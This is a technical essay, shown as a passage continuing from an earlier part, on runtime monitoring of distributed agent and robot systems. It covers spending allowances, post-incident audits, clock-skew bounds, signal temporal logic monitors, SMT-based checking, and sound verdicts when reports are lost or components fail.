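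With allowances, each agent gets $100 and checks only its own balance. Each agent in effect promises not to spend the others' shares, so the limit holds however slow the network is. But an agent that needs $150 for a purchase has to refuse it even if the fleet has spent only $200, which is the same problem Alice had.

Agents can reduce this cost by transferring money. The sender subtracts the amount from its allowance before it sends the message, and the receiver adds it on arrival, counting each transfer only once. At every consistent cut, the money spent, the remaining allowances and the transfers in transit then add up to $1,000. A lost message wastes part of the budget but cannot cause overspending. The central ledger makes better use of the money, so it is preferable when the agents are reliably connected to it and can tolerate the delay, but allowances are safer when the connection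 is unreliable.

### An audit after an incident

An audit does not prevent failures and can take days, so an exhaustive search of global states may be feasible. The auditor should determine separately whether the system broke its requirement and whether each component acted reasonably on the information it had. If the Committer merged on a valid guard, replacing the Committer will not help, because the design allowed the merge. If the failure was already in the Committer's causal past when it merged, the fault lies in the Committer or its guard.

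To answer the second question, the auditor has to ignore the failure at t3 and recompute the guard from c2's causal past.

The team must decide what to keep long before any incident. Landers and Kramer prove that if the only causal links between two messages run through a third, discarding that third message's links destroys the evidence of their order. For example, a failure report may have gone to the Orchestrator, which then told the Committer to merge. Or the Committer may have merged first and notified the Orchestrator, which then requested the test that failed. Without the Orchestrator's links, the two histories can look identical. A vector clock stored with the merge and another with the failure would still distinguish them. This doesn't require the messages' text, so a team can delete confidential prompts and keep the clocks.

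The auditor also has to know whose logs to collect. Moses describes an agent that must print the largest number held by anyone in a network. Even after receiving all four members' numbers, the agent cannot safely print the largest if there might be a fifth member. Likewise, finding no violation in four logs proves little if there may be a fifth agent.

### Local guards with snapshots behind them

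Most systems will need both a guard to act in time and snapshots to catch what the guard misses. In the merge system, the Committer can apply its guard immediately, and a collector can take a snapshot every hour. The condition "someone merged version B, and B has failed" is stable, so any snapshot that starts after both events will show it. A faulty merge then goes unnoticed for at most an hour plus the time the snapshot takes, after which the team can revert it.

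In the spending system, allowances control each payment and snapshots check that the accounts add up. An agent that ignored its allowance would not trigger any other agent's guard, but the snapshot would show the excess. The collector could then tell the other nine agents to stop. They could spend up to $900 before that message arrives, if each has a full $100 allowance. Allowances of $50, with the other $500 in reserve, would halve that maximum, but agents would need top-ups more often.

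Information can also flow from snapshots to guards. A collector might detect that every reviewer has finished with version A and announce it. Since that fact is permanent, any guard can rely on the announcement indefinitely. However, Chandy and Misra show that detecting the end of a computation can take at least as many extra messages as the computation itself sent. This may be acceptable for language-model agents, because a short status message uses far fewer resources than a model call.

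Audit results also show whether a stricter guard would be worthwhile. Suppose audits find that 3 of 1,000 merges later failed the additional tests, and each revert took 20 minutes. Waiting 40 more minutes for the final pass on every merge would have delayed patches by 667 hours in total to save one hour of reverting. The stricter guard would be worthwhile only if each faulty merge did as much harm as about 220 hours of delay. That is unlikely for a branch that only developers use but quite possible for one that controls robots.

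## Using clocks that agree only to within a known bound

If clocks may differ by any amount, an auditor who searches the possible orders of events in the merge example gets the answer "unknown". But most machines keep their clocks roughly synchronized, and a guaranteed limit on the difference can settle some such cases.

### How a skew bound adds order

At any instant, two components' clocks differ by less than the skew bound ε. An event stamped t on one clock comes before an event stamped t′ on another whenever t + ε ≤ t′, because at the instant of the first event the other clock reads less than t + ε and so has not yet reached t′.

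Adding these pairs to the order that messages create removes some of the 12 consistent cuts in the merge example. Ψ is again the dangerous condition, in which the test has failed while the Committer still holds the pass and has not decided.

| Skew bound ε | Order added by the clocks | Consistent cuts | Did the run pass through Ψ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 | Unknown |
| 0.5 s | c1 before t3 | 10 | Unknown |
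| 0.1 s | c1 before t3, t3 before c2 | 9 | Certainly |
| 0.05 s | c1 before t3, t3 and t4 before c2 | 8 | Certainly |

With ε = 0.5 s, the Committer must have received the pass before the test failed, which removes the cuts (3, 0) and (4, 0). With ε = 0.1 s, the failure must also have come before the decision. This removes (2, 2), the only cut through which the run could have avoided Ψ. The answer changes at ε = 0.3 s, the difference between the clock readings for the failure (10.00) and the decision (10.30).

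The Committer's guard doesn't change. With ε = 0.1 s the failure certainly came first, but no message about it had reached the Committer, so it is still outside the causal past of the decision. A system that uses both clock order and causal order should store them separately. Otherwise, an auditor could blame the Committer for ignoring a failure it had received no message about.

In larger systems, clocks can greatly reduce the search. The earlier example had ten components with 100 events each, and about 1.1 × 10²⁰ consistent cuts. Suppose each component acts once per round, and every event in a round is at least ε later than every event in the round before. Then only the order of events within a round is uncertain, which leaves 100 × (2¹⁰ − 1) + 1 = 102,301 cuts. The number still roughly doubles with each extra component, and it rises steeply if ε covers several rounds. Tekken Valapil,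 Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues (2017) point out in *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* that the general problem remains NP-complete, because all the components may change state within a single interval of length ε.

Papers define ε in two ways. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the maximum difference between any two clocks. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) defines it as each clock's maximum distance from an imaginary reference clock. Two clocks that each stay within 0.05 s of a reference can differ by 0.1 s, so the second kind of bound must be doubled to compare it with the first. All values of ε below are limits on the difference between two clocks.

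### Signal temporal logic and retimings

Robots and other physical systems need a logic for quantities that change continuously and for deadlines in seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes such quantities as signals. It has this grammar, in which I is an interval of time:

```
φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ1 ∧ φ2 | φ1 U_I φ2
```

- p compares a function of the signals with zero. For example, "the distance between the robots minus 1 m is greater than 0" means that they are more than a metre apart.
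- φ1 U_I φ2 holds at time t if φ2 holds at some later time t′ with t′ − t in I, and φ1 holds from t until t′.

Two abbreviations cover most requirements. F_I φ means that φ holds at some point within the interval I from now, and G_I φ means that φ holds throughout that interval. Without an interval, F and G apply to the rest of the run. "The Committer is informed of every failure within a second" becomes G(failed → F_[0,1] informed).

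These formulas assume a single timeline. Koll and Abbas object that measuring the deadline on the TestRunner's clock or the Committer's would be arbitrary, and that engineers mean a second of real time. Like Bonakdarpour and colleagues, they keep the formula unchanged and consider every way the local clocks could have lined up with real time.

Each such alignment is a retiming. It gives every component i a strictly increasing function cᵢ, where cᵢ(T) is the reading of that component's clock at real time T. In Bonakdarpour and colleagues' version, all clocks must stay within ε of each other and of real time. If xᵢ is the signal recorded on the component's own clock, the signal's value at real time T is xᵢ(cᵢ(T)). There are infinitely many retimings, because the clocks may speed up and slow down as long as they stay within the bound.

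In the merge example, one clock records the failure at 10.00 s, and the other records the Committer receiving the report at 10.90 s. A retiming can move each event by almost ε, in opposite directions, so the real delay is within 2ε of 0.90 s. With ε = 0.05 s, the delay is under a second in every retiming, so the system met its deadline. With ε = 0.1 s, the delay could be between 0.70 and 1.10 s, so we can't tell whether the system met the deadline.

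### Alarms and all-clears

Koll and Abbas count a formula as satisfied if at least one retiming satisfies it. They monitor the negation of the requirement, so a match means the system may have broken the requirement. Bonakdarpour and colleagues monitor the requirement itself and report "satisfied" or "violated" only if every retiming gives the same verdict.

| Retimings in which the system meets the requirement | Koll and Abbas | Bonakdarpour and colleagues |
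|---|---|---|
| All | No match | Satisfied |
| Some | Match | Unknown |
| None | Match | Violated |

Like the earlier leak alarm, a collision warning should sound whenever a violation is possible, so it should follow Koll and Abbas. An all-clear needs the verdict "satisfied", or equivalently no match, because it is unsafe if even one retiming contains a violation. Only the three-valued verdict distinguishes the second row from the third, which matters to someone deciding whether to revert a merge or replace a component.

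### Exact answers from a solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. Tekken Valapil and colleagues use one, Z3, to look for a global state in which a given condition holds. Each component has a variable for its clock reading in that state. The constraints require that the readings differ by no more than the known bound, that every message received has already been sent, and that each component's values match its log.

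In the merge example, the run avoids Ψ only if the Committer decides before the test fails. To ask whether that is possible, let lT and lC be the two clock readings:

```
|lT − lC| < ε
lC ≥ 9.40   →  lT ≥ 9.00      (the pass)
lC ≥ 10.90  →  lT ≥ 10.25     (the failure report)
lC ≥ 10.30  ∧  lT < 10.00     (decided, not yet failed)
```

With ε = 0.5 s, a solver could return lT = 9.95 and lC = 10.30. With ε = 0.1 s, it would find no solution, which proves that the failure came first. A second query, with Ψ itself in the last line, has a solution for every ε, for example lT = lC = 10.10. The two queries together give the verdict "unknown" for ε = 0.5 s and "violated" for ε = 0.1 s.

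The message constraints rule out cuts that the clock bound alone allows. Without them, ε = 0.5 s would leave 11 cuts instead of 10, and in the extra cut the Committer has a pass that the TestRunner has not yet sent. Tekken Valapil and colleagues give an example with two processes that take turns using a resource. The first stops at 50 and the second starts at 55, so they may overlap if ε is greater than 5. If the first process sends a message at 51 and the second receives it at 54, they cannot overlap however large ε is. Neither Koll and Abbas nor Bonakdarpour and colleagues include messages in their definitions of retimings, so their monitors would raise an alarm in this case that a message log could show to be false.

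Tekken Valapil and colleagues timestamp events with hybrid logical clocks. Each timestamp consists of the highest clock reading available to the component, whether from its own clock or from a message, and a counter that breaks ties. Unlike a vector clock, it does not grow with the number of components. But, as with Lamport's numbers, timestamps alone cannot show which events were concurrent, so receivers also have to report each matching send and receive to the monitor.

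Tests of the method used simulated runs of ten processes whose clocks agreed to within ε = 10 ms, usually with each process sending about 1,000 messages per second. One test gave each process a 100 ms time slot and required it to leave the last 10 ms unused to allow for clock differences. The simulation made processes overstay by 1 ms in 10% of cases, and checking for overlaps took less time than checking conditions on random data. More frequent messages rule out some orders of events but made checking slower, presumably because each message adds a constraint. If the solver takes three seconds to check one second of a run, three machines taking one-second segments in turn can keep up, but each verdict arrives three seconds late.

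To check a formula with deadlines, the solver has to find a whole retiming, not just a single global state. In *Monitoring Signal Temporal Logic in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems*, Momtaz, Abbas and Bonakdarpour (2023) encode that search for all of STL and split the run into segments to keep it manageable. After each segment, they rewrite the formula to cover only what is left to check. For example, if p must hold for five seconds and has held for the first three, the formula for the next segment requires it to hold for two more.

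Exact checking is still slow. Bonakdarpour and colleagues ran a variant of this monitor on one-second recordings with 20 samples per second. It took 1.9 to 45 seconds for a system of water tanks and 2.7 to 322 seconds for a swarm of drones, except with four drones and ε at 0.20 or 0.25 s, when it exceeded the six-minute limit. Their variant is slower than the original, so these times somewhat overstate how long exact checking takes. Still, a collision warning that takes minutes would come too late, so on this evidence exact checking suits audits better than warnings.

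### Faster answers from segments

Bonakdarpour and colleagues' monitor runs faster because it no longer tracks whole retimings. A signal that changes at t on its own clock changes somewhere between t − ε and t + ε in real time. The monitor divides the timeline at the endpoints of all these intervals. For each segment, it lists the sequences of values each signal could take, ignoring exactly when the changes occur. It then combines these sequences across signals in every possible alignment and evaluates the formula one operator at a time.

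In the merge example with ε = 0.1 s, the test fails between 9.90 and 10.10 and the Committer decides between 10.20 and 10.40. From 10.10 to 10.20, the test must have failed and the Committer cannot have decided yet, so the violation is certain.

With ε = 0.2 s, the intervals 9.80 to 10.20 and 10.10 to 10.50 overlap. The fast monitor places the two events independently, so it allows for a failure at 10.15 and a decision at 10.12, and returns "unknown". But that combination would need clocks 0.33 s apart, which is more than ε allows, so the exact verdict is still "violated". The fast monitor misses this violation for any ε above 0.15 s and up to 0.30 s. Placing the events independently can only add possibilities, so when the fast monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", it is correct.

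On random signals, the fast monitor was 2,320 to 397,000 times as fast as the exact one wherever the exact one finished, and it averaged under 1.4 ms in every configuration. For the water tanks, where the total pressure must stay above a threshold, it was up to 5.1 million times as fast. That figure depends on a shortcut that keeps only the lowest and highest possible values in each segment. Without the shortcut, the fast monitor took up to 50 seconds and was slower than the exact one for four tanks with ε = 0.4 s. Part of the gap also comes from the implementation, since one monitor is a C++ program and the other is a Python program that calls a solver.

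The loss of precision is serious for the formulas that matter most in practice. Bonakdarpour and colleagues tested requirements of the form "every request gets a response within one (or two) time units" and counted how often the fast monitor returned "unknown" when the exact monitor reached a verdict.

| Deadline | "Unknown" when the system met the requirement | "Unknown" when it broke the requirement |
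|---|---|---|
| 1 time unit | 7% | 68.9% |
| 2 time units | 12.3% | 75.2% |

The fast monitor is therefore good at confirming that a property holds and bad at confirming violations. It seems to do much better on formulas without deadlines, with 0% extra "unknown" verdicts in some configurations, but many of the random runs were easy because the first or last values decided the answer. In the harder runs, the fast monitor missed about half of the verdicts that the exact one reached.

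They estimate that using the fast monitor first, and the exact one only when the answer is "unknown", reduces the total time by just 21%, because the third of runs that the fast monitor left undecided accounted for 79% of the exact monitor's time. This approach therefore helps little if a team needs every verdict, but far more if it needs only quick all-clears and can treat "unknown" as a reason to slow down or ask a person.

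The method also works during a run, for formulas about the past. Future events can affect at most the last ε of the signals received so far, so the monitor gives its verdict for the moment ε before the end. For formulas without deadlines, the monitor needs to keep only the last 2ε of the signals and a summary of its latest results. On random signals, it processed each new portion of data in less than 2 ms, however long the run had lasted.

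### Finding every moment of possible danger

The monitors above give one verdict for a formula at one point in time. Koll and Abbas's monitor instead returns every combination of clock readings at which the formula could hold, so an engineer can see when a fleet may have been in danger.

Computing this for all of STL would mean keeping track of which retimings satisfy which part of a formula. In the merge example with ε = 0.5 s, one retiming has the failure before the decision and another has the decision first. Each statement is possible, but both together are not, so a monitor cannot combine the two answers without remembering the retimings behind them. Koll and Abbas avoid this with a fragment they call DiSTL:

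```
α ::= true | false | p | ¬p | α ∨ α | α ∧ α
φ ::= α | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ α | F_I φ | G_I α | α U_I φ
```

Here each p compares one component's signal with a constant. At least one side of every "and" must be free of temporal operators, which is enough to avoid the problem. The fragment can express the negation of a response requirement, F_I(request ∧ G_[0,2] ¬response), meaning that at some point a request goes without a response for two seconds. It cannot directly express that two robots are too close, because that condition compares two components' signals.

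The monitor treats the clock readings as coordinates in a space with one dimension per component and one for real time. The points where a formula could hold form a region with flat sides, and each operator shifts or combines regions. The exact algorithm's worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of components, so the implementation encloses every region in rectangular boxes. This can add false alarms, but it never makes the monitor miss a possible violation.

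Koll and Abbas tested it on random six-second signals with ε = 0.1 s and counted how many components it could handle in under six seconds on a laptop.

| Condition | Components |
|---|---|
| All signals are non-negative at once | 57 |
| One signal stays non-negative until at least one of the others is non-negative throughout a period | 9 |
| Within 1 to 2 s, a 3-second period starts in which at least one signal is non-negative at every moment | 6 |

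The claim that the method works with 50 or more agents therefore applies only to the first condition, which has no temporal operator. Even there, running time varied widely. With 63 components, one set of signals took 0.2 seconds and another took 95. The monitor can stop as soon as the regions have nothing in common, and random signals are rarely all non-negative at once, so a fleet whose conditions often hold together could be slower. The experiments measured running time but not false alarms, so they don't show how many false alarms the boxes add.

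### Timed automata on every component

The monitors described so far send everything to one place. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Henry, Jéron and colleagues, 2024) gives each component its own monitor, and the monitors send each other their timestamped events. The requirement is a timed automaton, a state machine with stopwatches that its transitions can test and reset. One example requirement is that nobody may be logged in to the same account on two terminals at once.

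Messages can take any length of time but arrive in the order sent. A monitor therefore takes the earliest of the latest timestamps it has received from each component and subtracts ε/2, the most any clock can differ from the reference. The monitor has received every event up to the resulting time, so it can safely give a verdict for that period. For the events in that period, it goes through every order the timestamps allow and keeps the set of states the automaton could be in.

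In the merge example with ε = 0.1 s, suppose the Committer's monitor has received the TestRunner's events up to t4, stamped 10.25, when its own clock reads 10.90. It can then judge the run up to 10.20. By 10.20 the test had certainly failed and the Committer had certainly not decided, so the monitor reports a violation, 0.6 seconds after the Committer's decision.

Henry and colleagues prove that their monitor's "true" and "false" verdicts are always correct. They guarantee such a verdict only if it would stay the same when every event's real time is off by up to ε. This margin is needed because a clock's timestamp may already be off by ε/2, and the monitor allows for another ε/2. If the verdict depends on the order of two events, a real gap of more than 2ε between them is therefore enough to guarantee it. With a smaller gap, the monitor's answer depends on how the clocks happened to differ.

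The method has no implementation yet, and Henry and colleagues leave its efficiency to future work. The number of possible orders could be a problem for busy systems. A component that stops reporting also delays every verdict, because the earliest of the components' latest timestamps no longer advances. Henry and colleagues assume that quiet components send empty reports from time to time.

### Quadcopters that exchange reachable sets

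All these methods check events that have already happened. Robots can use clocks with a known skew bound to rule out a collision in advance, by sharing their reachable sets for the near future. A robot's reachable set contains every position it could occupy during a given period, based on its current position and physical capabilities.

Suppose quadcopters A and B can each fly at up to 2 m/s. At 10.0 on its own clock, A calculates that it will stay within a metre of its present position until 10.5, and it sends that sphere to B. With ε = 0.1 s, the period may start as late as 10.1 on B's clock and end as early as 10.4, so B can rely on the sphere only between those times. If B's reachable set for that interval is always more than a metre from A's sphere, the quadcopters will stay at least a metre apart, and B can establish this without another message from A.

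The method works without a central monitor because a speed limit keeps A inside its sphere until the period ends, though A can move freely within it. If the next message is late, the old sphere expires, and B has to slow down or move away.

A larger ε shortens the usable period, which would fall to zero at ε = 0.25 s. A could compute its set for a longer period, but the sphere would grow by 2 m for every extra second. Since overlapping spheres mean only that a collision is possible, the robots would then give way to each other more often than necessary. Shorter periods reduce this problem but require more messages.

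### When the assumed bound is wrong

Every method above takes ε as given. If the clocks can be further apart than ε, verdicts that look certain may be false. In the merge example, a monitor that assumes ε = 0.1 s reports a certain violation even if the Committer's clock is 0.35 s ahead and the merge came first. In the example of two processes taking turns, a monitor that assumes ε = 4 reports that no violation occurred even if the clocks differ by 6 and the processes used the resource at the same time. Overestimating ε is safer than underestimating it because it only causes more "unknown" verdicts and more false alarms.

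Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems*, worked out how much each mistake costs. They consider n components, each with a local condition that becomes true at random with probability β per millisecond. The monitor reports every case in which all n conditions could have been true together. If the conditions are true only for an instant, the chance that all the others fall within x milliseconds of a given one is

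f(x) = (1 − (1 − β)ˣ)ⁿ⁻¹,

because each of the other n − 1 components has to contribute an event in that time.

Precision is the share of reported cases that are possible under the true bound. If the assumed bound is too large, it equals f(true bound) / f(assumed bound). Recall is the share of possible cases that the monitor reports. If the assumed bound is too small, it equals f(assumed bound) / f(true bound). For 20 components and β = 0.01, the formulas give these values:

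| True bound | Assumed bound | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 100 ms | 100% | 0.3% |
| 200 ms | 180 ms | 100% | 51% |
| 200 ms | 220 ms | 59% | 100% |
| 200 ms | 300 ms | 17% | 100% |
| 600 ms | 540 ms | 100% | 96% |
| 600 ms | 660 ms | 98% | 100% |

With a true bound of 200 ms, a 10% error in the monitor's bound, in either direction, makes it miss about half of the cases or raise false alarms in about two in five reports. With a true bound of 600 ms, the same error hardly matters, because nearly every combination of events already falls within the bound. Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues call the first situation hypersensitive. Tighter clocks therefore make it more important to know the bound accurately. A team can easily overlook this when it improves its synchronisation but leaves the monitor's settings alone.

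Their simulations agreed with the formulas. The model assumes that the conditions are independent, and real ones often are not, since a single leak can trigger several detectors. When the simulated conditions were dependent, the formulas still fitted reasonably well once n and β were adjusted. But the adjustment varies with the kind of dependence, so a team would have to fit it to its own data before relying on numbers like those in the table.

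For safety requirements, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues suggest accepting some false alarms to miss fewer violations, particularly if violations are rare and people can investigate each report. If a condition occurs often, they suggest accepting some missed detections to reduce false alarms, because the monitor will have other chances to detect the condition.

### Where the bound comes from

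Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), by requesting the time from a server. The reply is slightly out of date when it arrives, and the computer cannot measure how much of the delay came before the server read its clock. If it treats the delays before and after that reading as equal, its error is at most half the round trip. Its clock also drifts between requests.

Suppose a computer requests the time from a server every 64 seconds, the round trip takes 20 ms, and the computer's clock may gain or lose 50 microseconds per second. The clock can be off by up to 10 ms after a request and drift by another 3.2 ms before the next one. Two such clocks can differ by up to 26.4 ms, plus any difference between their servers if they use different ones. A computer that loses contact with its server can drift by over 4 seconds in a day, so a fixed ε is safe only if computers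 stop issuing timestamps, or mark them as unreliable, after too long without contact.

The bound has to cover logging delay as well as the difference between the clocks. If the logging software stamps an event 0.2 seconds after it happened, the effect on the order of events is the same as if the clock were 0.2 seconds ahead. For language-model agents, this delay may well exceed the difference between the clocks, for example if the log records a tool call when the result comes back rather than when the tool acts. A team can measure the delay by comparing the agent's log with the tool's own.

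Messages provide a check on the bound. A message cannot arrive before the sender sends it, so if the receiver's timestamp is earlier than the sender's by ε or more, the bound is wrong. In the merge example, the TestRunner sent the pass at 9.00 on its clock and the Committer received it at 9.40 on its own. The Committer's clock was therefore less than 0.40 s ahead at that moment, even if nobody had synchronised the clocks. The auditor needs a slightly tighter limit, because the failure certainly came first only if the Committer's clock was at most 0.30 s ahead. If messages between the two machines always take at least 0.15 s, the limit falls to 0.25 s. Clocks drift very little in the 0.9 seconds before the decision, so that limit would establish that the Committer merged a patch that had already failed.

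## Giving verdicts when reports are missing or components fail

A monitor can miss a violation if a report is lost, even when every clock is perfect. Suppose both components in the merge example send their events to a monitor, and the network loses the TestRunner's report of the failure. The monitor then receives a pass followed by a merge, which looks like a run without a violation. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) work out when a monitor may still report "no violation". They focus particularly on attackers, because the events an attacker wants to hide are the ones that would reveal a violation.

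### Violations that later events cannot undo

In their model, an adversary may delay, reorder or drop any message and may permanently cut off a component, but it cannot forge or change an event. Every event the monitor has received therefore happened, but there may be other events it has not received.

The results cover violations that a finite set of events can prove. Formally, a violation P belongs to this class if there is a collection of finite "witness sets" such that, for every run with events T,

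P holds in T exactly when T contains at least one of the witness sets.

Every such violation is a stable property, because later events never remove a witness set. The two earlier examples, merging a version that has failed a test and overspending a joint budget, are both violations of this kind. In the first, the failure and the merge form a witness set. Taking steps in a forbidden order also qualifies, provided the steps are further apart than the skew bound.

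"No robot observed sector 4" does not qualify on its own, because a late report of an observation would refute it. It qualifies if every robot also commits to a final count of its events for the period, because those commitments and the events they cover can together prove that no observation took place.

### Why a monitor must sometimes answer "unknown"

Kekatos and colleagues consider three demands on a monitor:

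- It is sound if it never reports "no violation" when there was one, or "violation" when there was none.
- It is decisive if it never answers "unknown".
- It is available if it answers by every deadline.

They prove that no monitor can meet all three if the witness sets contain events from at least two components. Two runs of the merge example show why. In one, the tests find a fault in version B, the Committer merges B, and the adversary drops every message that mentions the fault. In the other, the tests find no fault and the Committer merges B.

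The monitor receives the same events in both runs. Since messages can take any length of time, it cannot use the absence of a failure report to distinguish the runs, so it must give the same verdict in both at the deadline. "No violation" is wrong in the first run and "violation" is wrong in the second, so only "unknown" avoids an error in both. The same argument works for any violation in the class if we hide one event of a minimal witness set from the monitor. The remaining events do not prove a violation, so the monitor cannot tell whether the hidden event took place.

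The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The evidence has to travel. If every witness set lies within one component, a monitor on that component needs no messages.
- Message delays have no limit. If every message arrived within a known time, silence after that time would be informative.
- The monitor has a deadline. Without one, it could wait for late reports. This only helps if the reports eventually arrive, however, and in the first run above they never do.

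A monitor that always answered "unknown" would be sound and available but useless. Kekatos and colleagues therefore also require a definite, correct answer within a bounded time whenever no event is missing.

This "unknown" has a different cause from the earlier ones, which arose because the order of events was uncertain even when no reports were missing. To distinguish the causes, each verdict includes a grade for the completeness of its evidence: intact, degraded, incomplete or unavailable. The monitor may report "no violation" only if the grade is intact. It may report a violation without an intact grade, because the events that prove the violation certainly happened.

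### Lost events and silent components

If each component numbers its own events, a monitor can detect a missing event from a gap in the numbers. For example, if the monitor has received the TestRunner's events 1, 2 and 4, it can tell that event 3, the failure, is missing. A gap always means that an event is missing, though the event may be late rather than lost. But if the network loses both events 3 and 4, the monitor has only events 1 and 2, which leave no gap, so it can't detect the loss.

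To make missing reports detectable, each component sends a short message called a beacon once per period, even if nothing has happened. Each beacon contains the component's highest event number so far and the current time. If the last event received from the TestRunner was number 2, a beacon with "4" and "10.50" shows that events 3 and 4 are missing.

The beacon may also fail to arrive, so the monitor needs a timer and marks a component as unavailable when its beacon is overdue. The timer has to run on the monitor because an adversary that silences a component also silences any alarm the component would send. Unlike a gap in the numbers, an overdue beacon may be a false alarm, since the component might only be slow. Confirming that the component is still running would not prove the alarm false, because its connection could be blocked.

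Kekatos and colleagues prove that a sound monitor can report "no violation" for a period only if every component must send a message during that period. If a component may send nothing, the monitor can never rule out that the component recorded the one event that would complete a witness set. One beacon per component per period is enough, however many events the component records.

### Dating the verdict

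A missing component looks the same as a healthy one until the timeout passes without a new beacon. Suppose the TestRunner sends a beacon at 9.50 and then loses its connection, and the monitor's timeout is two seconds. At 10.50 the monitor has received the merge and found no gap or overdue beacon. A verdict of "no violation as of 10.50" would be wrong, because the test failed at 10.00.

Kekatos and colleagues avoid this by dating each verdict at the evidence frontier, the latest time up to which every component has accounted for all its events. For each component, the monitor finds the latest beacon for which it has all the events. The frontier is the earliest of these beacon times. Here the frontier is 9.50, and the verdict "no violation up to 9.50" is true.

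They prove that a monitor that dates its verdicts this way never gives a false all-clear. If a component falls silent, the date stops advancing, and after the timeout the verdict becomes "unknown". The timeout affects only how soon people learn of the problem, so a poorly chosen value is less dangerous. But anyone who relies on the verdict has to check its date, because an all-clear up to 9.50 doesn't cover a release at 10.50.

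### Tests on a robot swarm

Kekatos and colleagues tested these mechanisms on the monitors of a four-robot surveillance swarm whose flight software ran in a simulator. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes such swarms, in which a language model interprets the commander's intent, allocates tasks, chooses sensors and replans after losses, while conventional controllers handle navigation and collision avoidance.

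The monitors checked three rules for the swarm as a whole. The robots may not jointly assemble a forbidden combination of information, must keep their total emissions within a budget, and may enter a sensitive zone only after authorisation. Each mission ran without faults, with one dropped event, or with one jammed robot. Together, the missions contained nine violations.

| Monitoring | False all-clears in nine incidents |
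|---|---|
| Separate guardrails on each robot | 9 |
| Central monitor that uses whatever arrives | 3 |
| Protocol with numbering, beacons and timeouts | 0 |

The guardrails were bound to fail because every witness set contained events from several robots. Their failure illustrates the problem but does not measure how often guardrails fail in general. The central monitor's three errors are more informative, because the monitor had access to events from the whole swarm but could not report that some were missing.

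Removing the check for gaps and the timer in separate tests showed that neither can replace the other. Without the check, the protocol gave one false all-clear when an event was dropped and none when a robot was jammed. Without the timer, it gave two false all-clears when a robot was jammed and none when an event was dropped.

A further experiment compared the cost of different reporting policies, using the rule about forbidden information and verdicts dated at the evidence frontier.

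| What each robot sends | Bytes per robot per period | False all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts | Violation detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events and a beacon | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 | Yes |
| Half the events and a beacon | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | No |
| A beacon only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | No |
| All events, no beacon | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 | No |

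Leaving out the beacon saves less than 7% of the data and produces 25 false all-clears. Leaving out events saves far more, but the monitor then returns "unknown" instead of detecting the violation. If bandwidth is short, the beacon should be the last thing omitted. Its size is fixed, so its share of the data falls from 19% with one event per period to under 2% with sixteen.

These results have several limits. The overhead experiment, like the two described next, used the deployed monitors but simulated the network and its timing, and the message sizes are nominal. To find the correct verdicts, Kekatos and colleagues ran essentially the same monitoring code on the complete set of events, so the tests could not reveal a badly written rule. They also assumed that every robot reports truthfully and that its timestamps never run backwards.

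The protocol also doesn't specify what a system should do after an "unknown" verdict. If it stops, an attacker can halt it by jamming one robot, but if it carries on, an attacker can use jamming to get around the rule. Stopping is usually safer before an irreversible action, such as a release.

### Components that join and leave

Some rules depend on which components currently belong to the system. Suppose four robots must each observe one sector during a given period, and the monitor stops receiving reports from robot 4. If the robot left the swarm before the period began, nobody observed its sector and the swarm broke the rule. If it observed the sector but lost its connection before reporting, the swarm followed the rule.

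Kekatos and colleagues prove that a sound monitor has to return "unknown" both when a robot has left and when an attacker has silenced it. This holds even if the monitor has a perfect detector of which robots can reach it, because the detector gives the same reading in both cases.

The solution is to treat joining and leaving as numbered events, like any others. A departure record shows that robot 4 left and how many events it had recorded by then, so the monitor can decide the question. If the record had no number, its loss could go unnoticed and the original problem would return.

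Three policies were compared in six simulated missions. In three missions a robot departed, and in the other three a robot was silenced. A monitor that treated silence as departure, and so stopped requiring coverage of that robot's sector, gave 24 false all-clears. A monitor that assumed silent robots were still members gave no false all-clears, but left 27 verdicts open that a departure record would have settled. A monitor with departure records gave no false all-clears and left none of those verdicts open.

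In language-model workflows that start and stop agents as needed, such records would also tell an auditor whose logs to collect.

### Losing the component that collects reports

In the swarm, robots send their events to a nearby coordinator robot, which forwards them to the monitor. An attacker may destroy the coordinator along with any events it has not yet forwarded.

Whether the monitor can detect the lost events depends partly on which component numbers them. If the coordinator does, its successor starts a new sequence, so the monitor receives two sequences without gaps and has no sign that events were lost. If each robot numbers its own events, the gap shows up in the robot's next report through the successor.

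The destroyed events are permanently lost if each robot deletes its copy of an event as soon as the coordinator confirms receipt. A robot that keeps its copies until the monitor confirms receipt can send the events again.

The experiment destroyed a coordinator at six different times for each combination. The monitor dated its verdicts at either the current time or the evidence frontier.

| Who numbers events | Date of the verdict | Who confirms receipt | Runs with a false all-clear | How long it lasted, in monitoring steps | Runs eventually resolved |
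|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Current time | Coordinator | 6 of 6 | 22 | 0 of 6 |
| Coordinator | Current time | Monitor | 6 of 6 | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Robot | Current time | Coordinator | 6 of 6 | 7 | 0 of 6 |
| Robot | Current time | Monitor | 6 of 6 | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Robot | Frontier | Coordinator | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Robot | Frontier | Monitor | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

In the first row, the false all-clear lasted for the rest of the mission. Kekatos and colleagues had thought that numbering by the robots would be enough, but the monitor was still wrong for seven steps, until the affected robot reported again. Only dating verdicts at the frontier removed the error, and those verdicts lagged by 4.3 steps on average. When they repeated three of the configurations with real messaging software and killed the coordinator's process, dating at the frontier again gave no false all-clears,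 while dating at the current time gave them in four to six of six runs.

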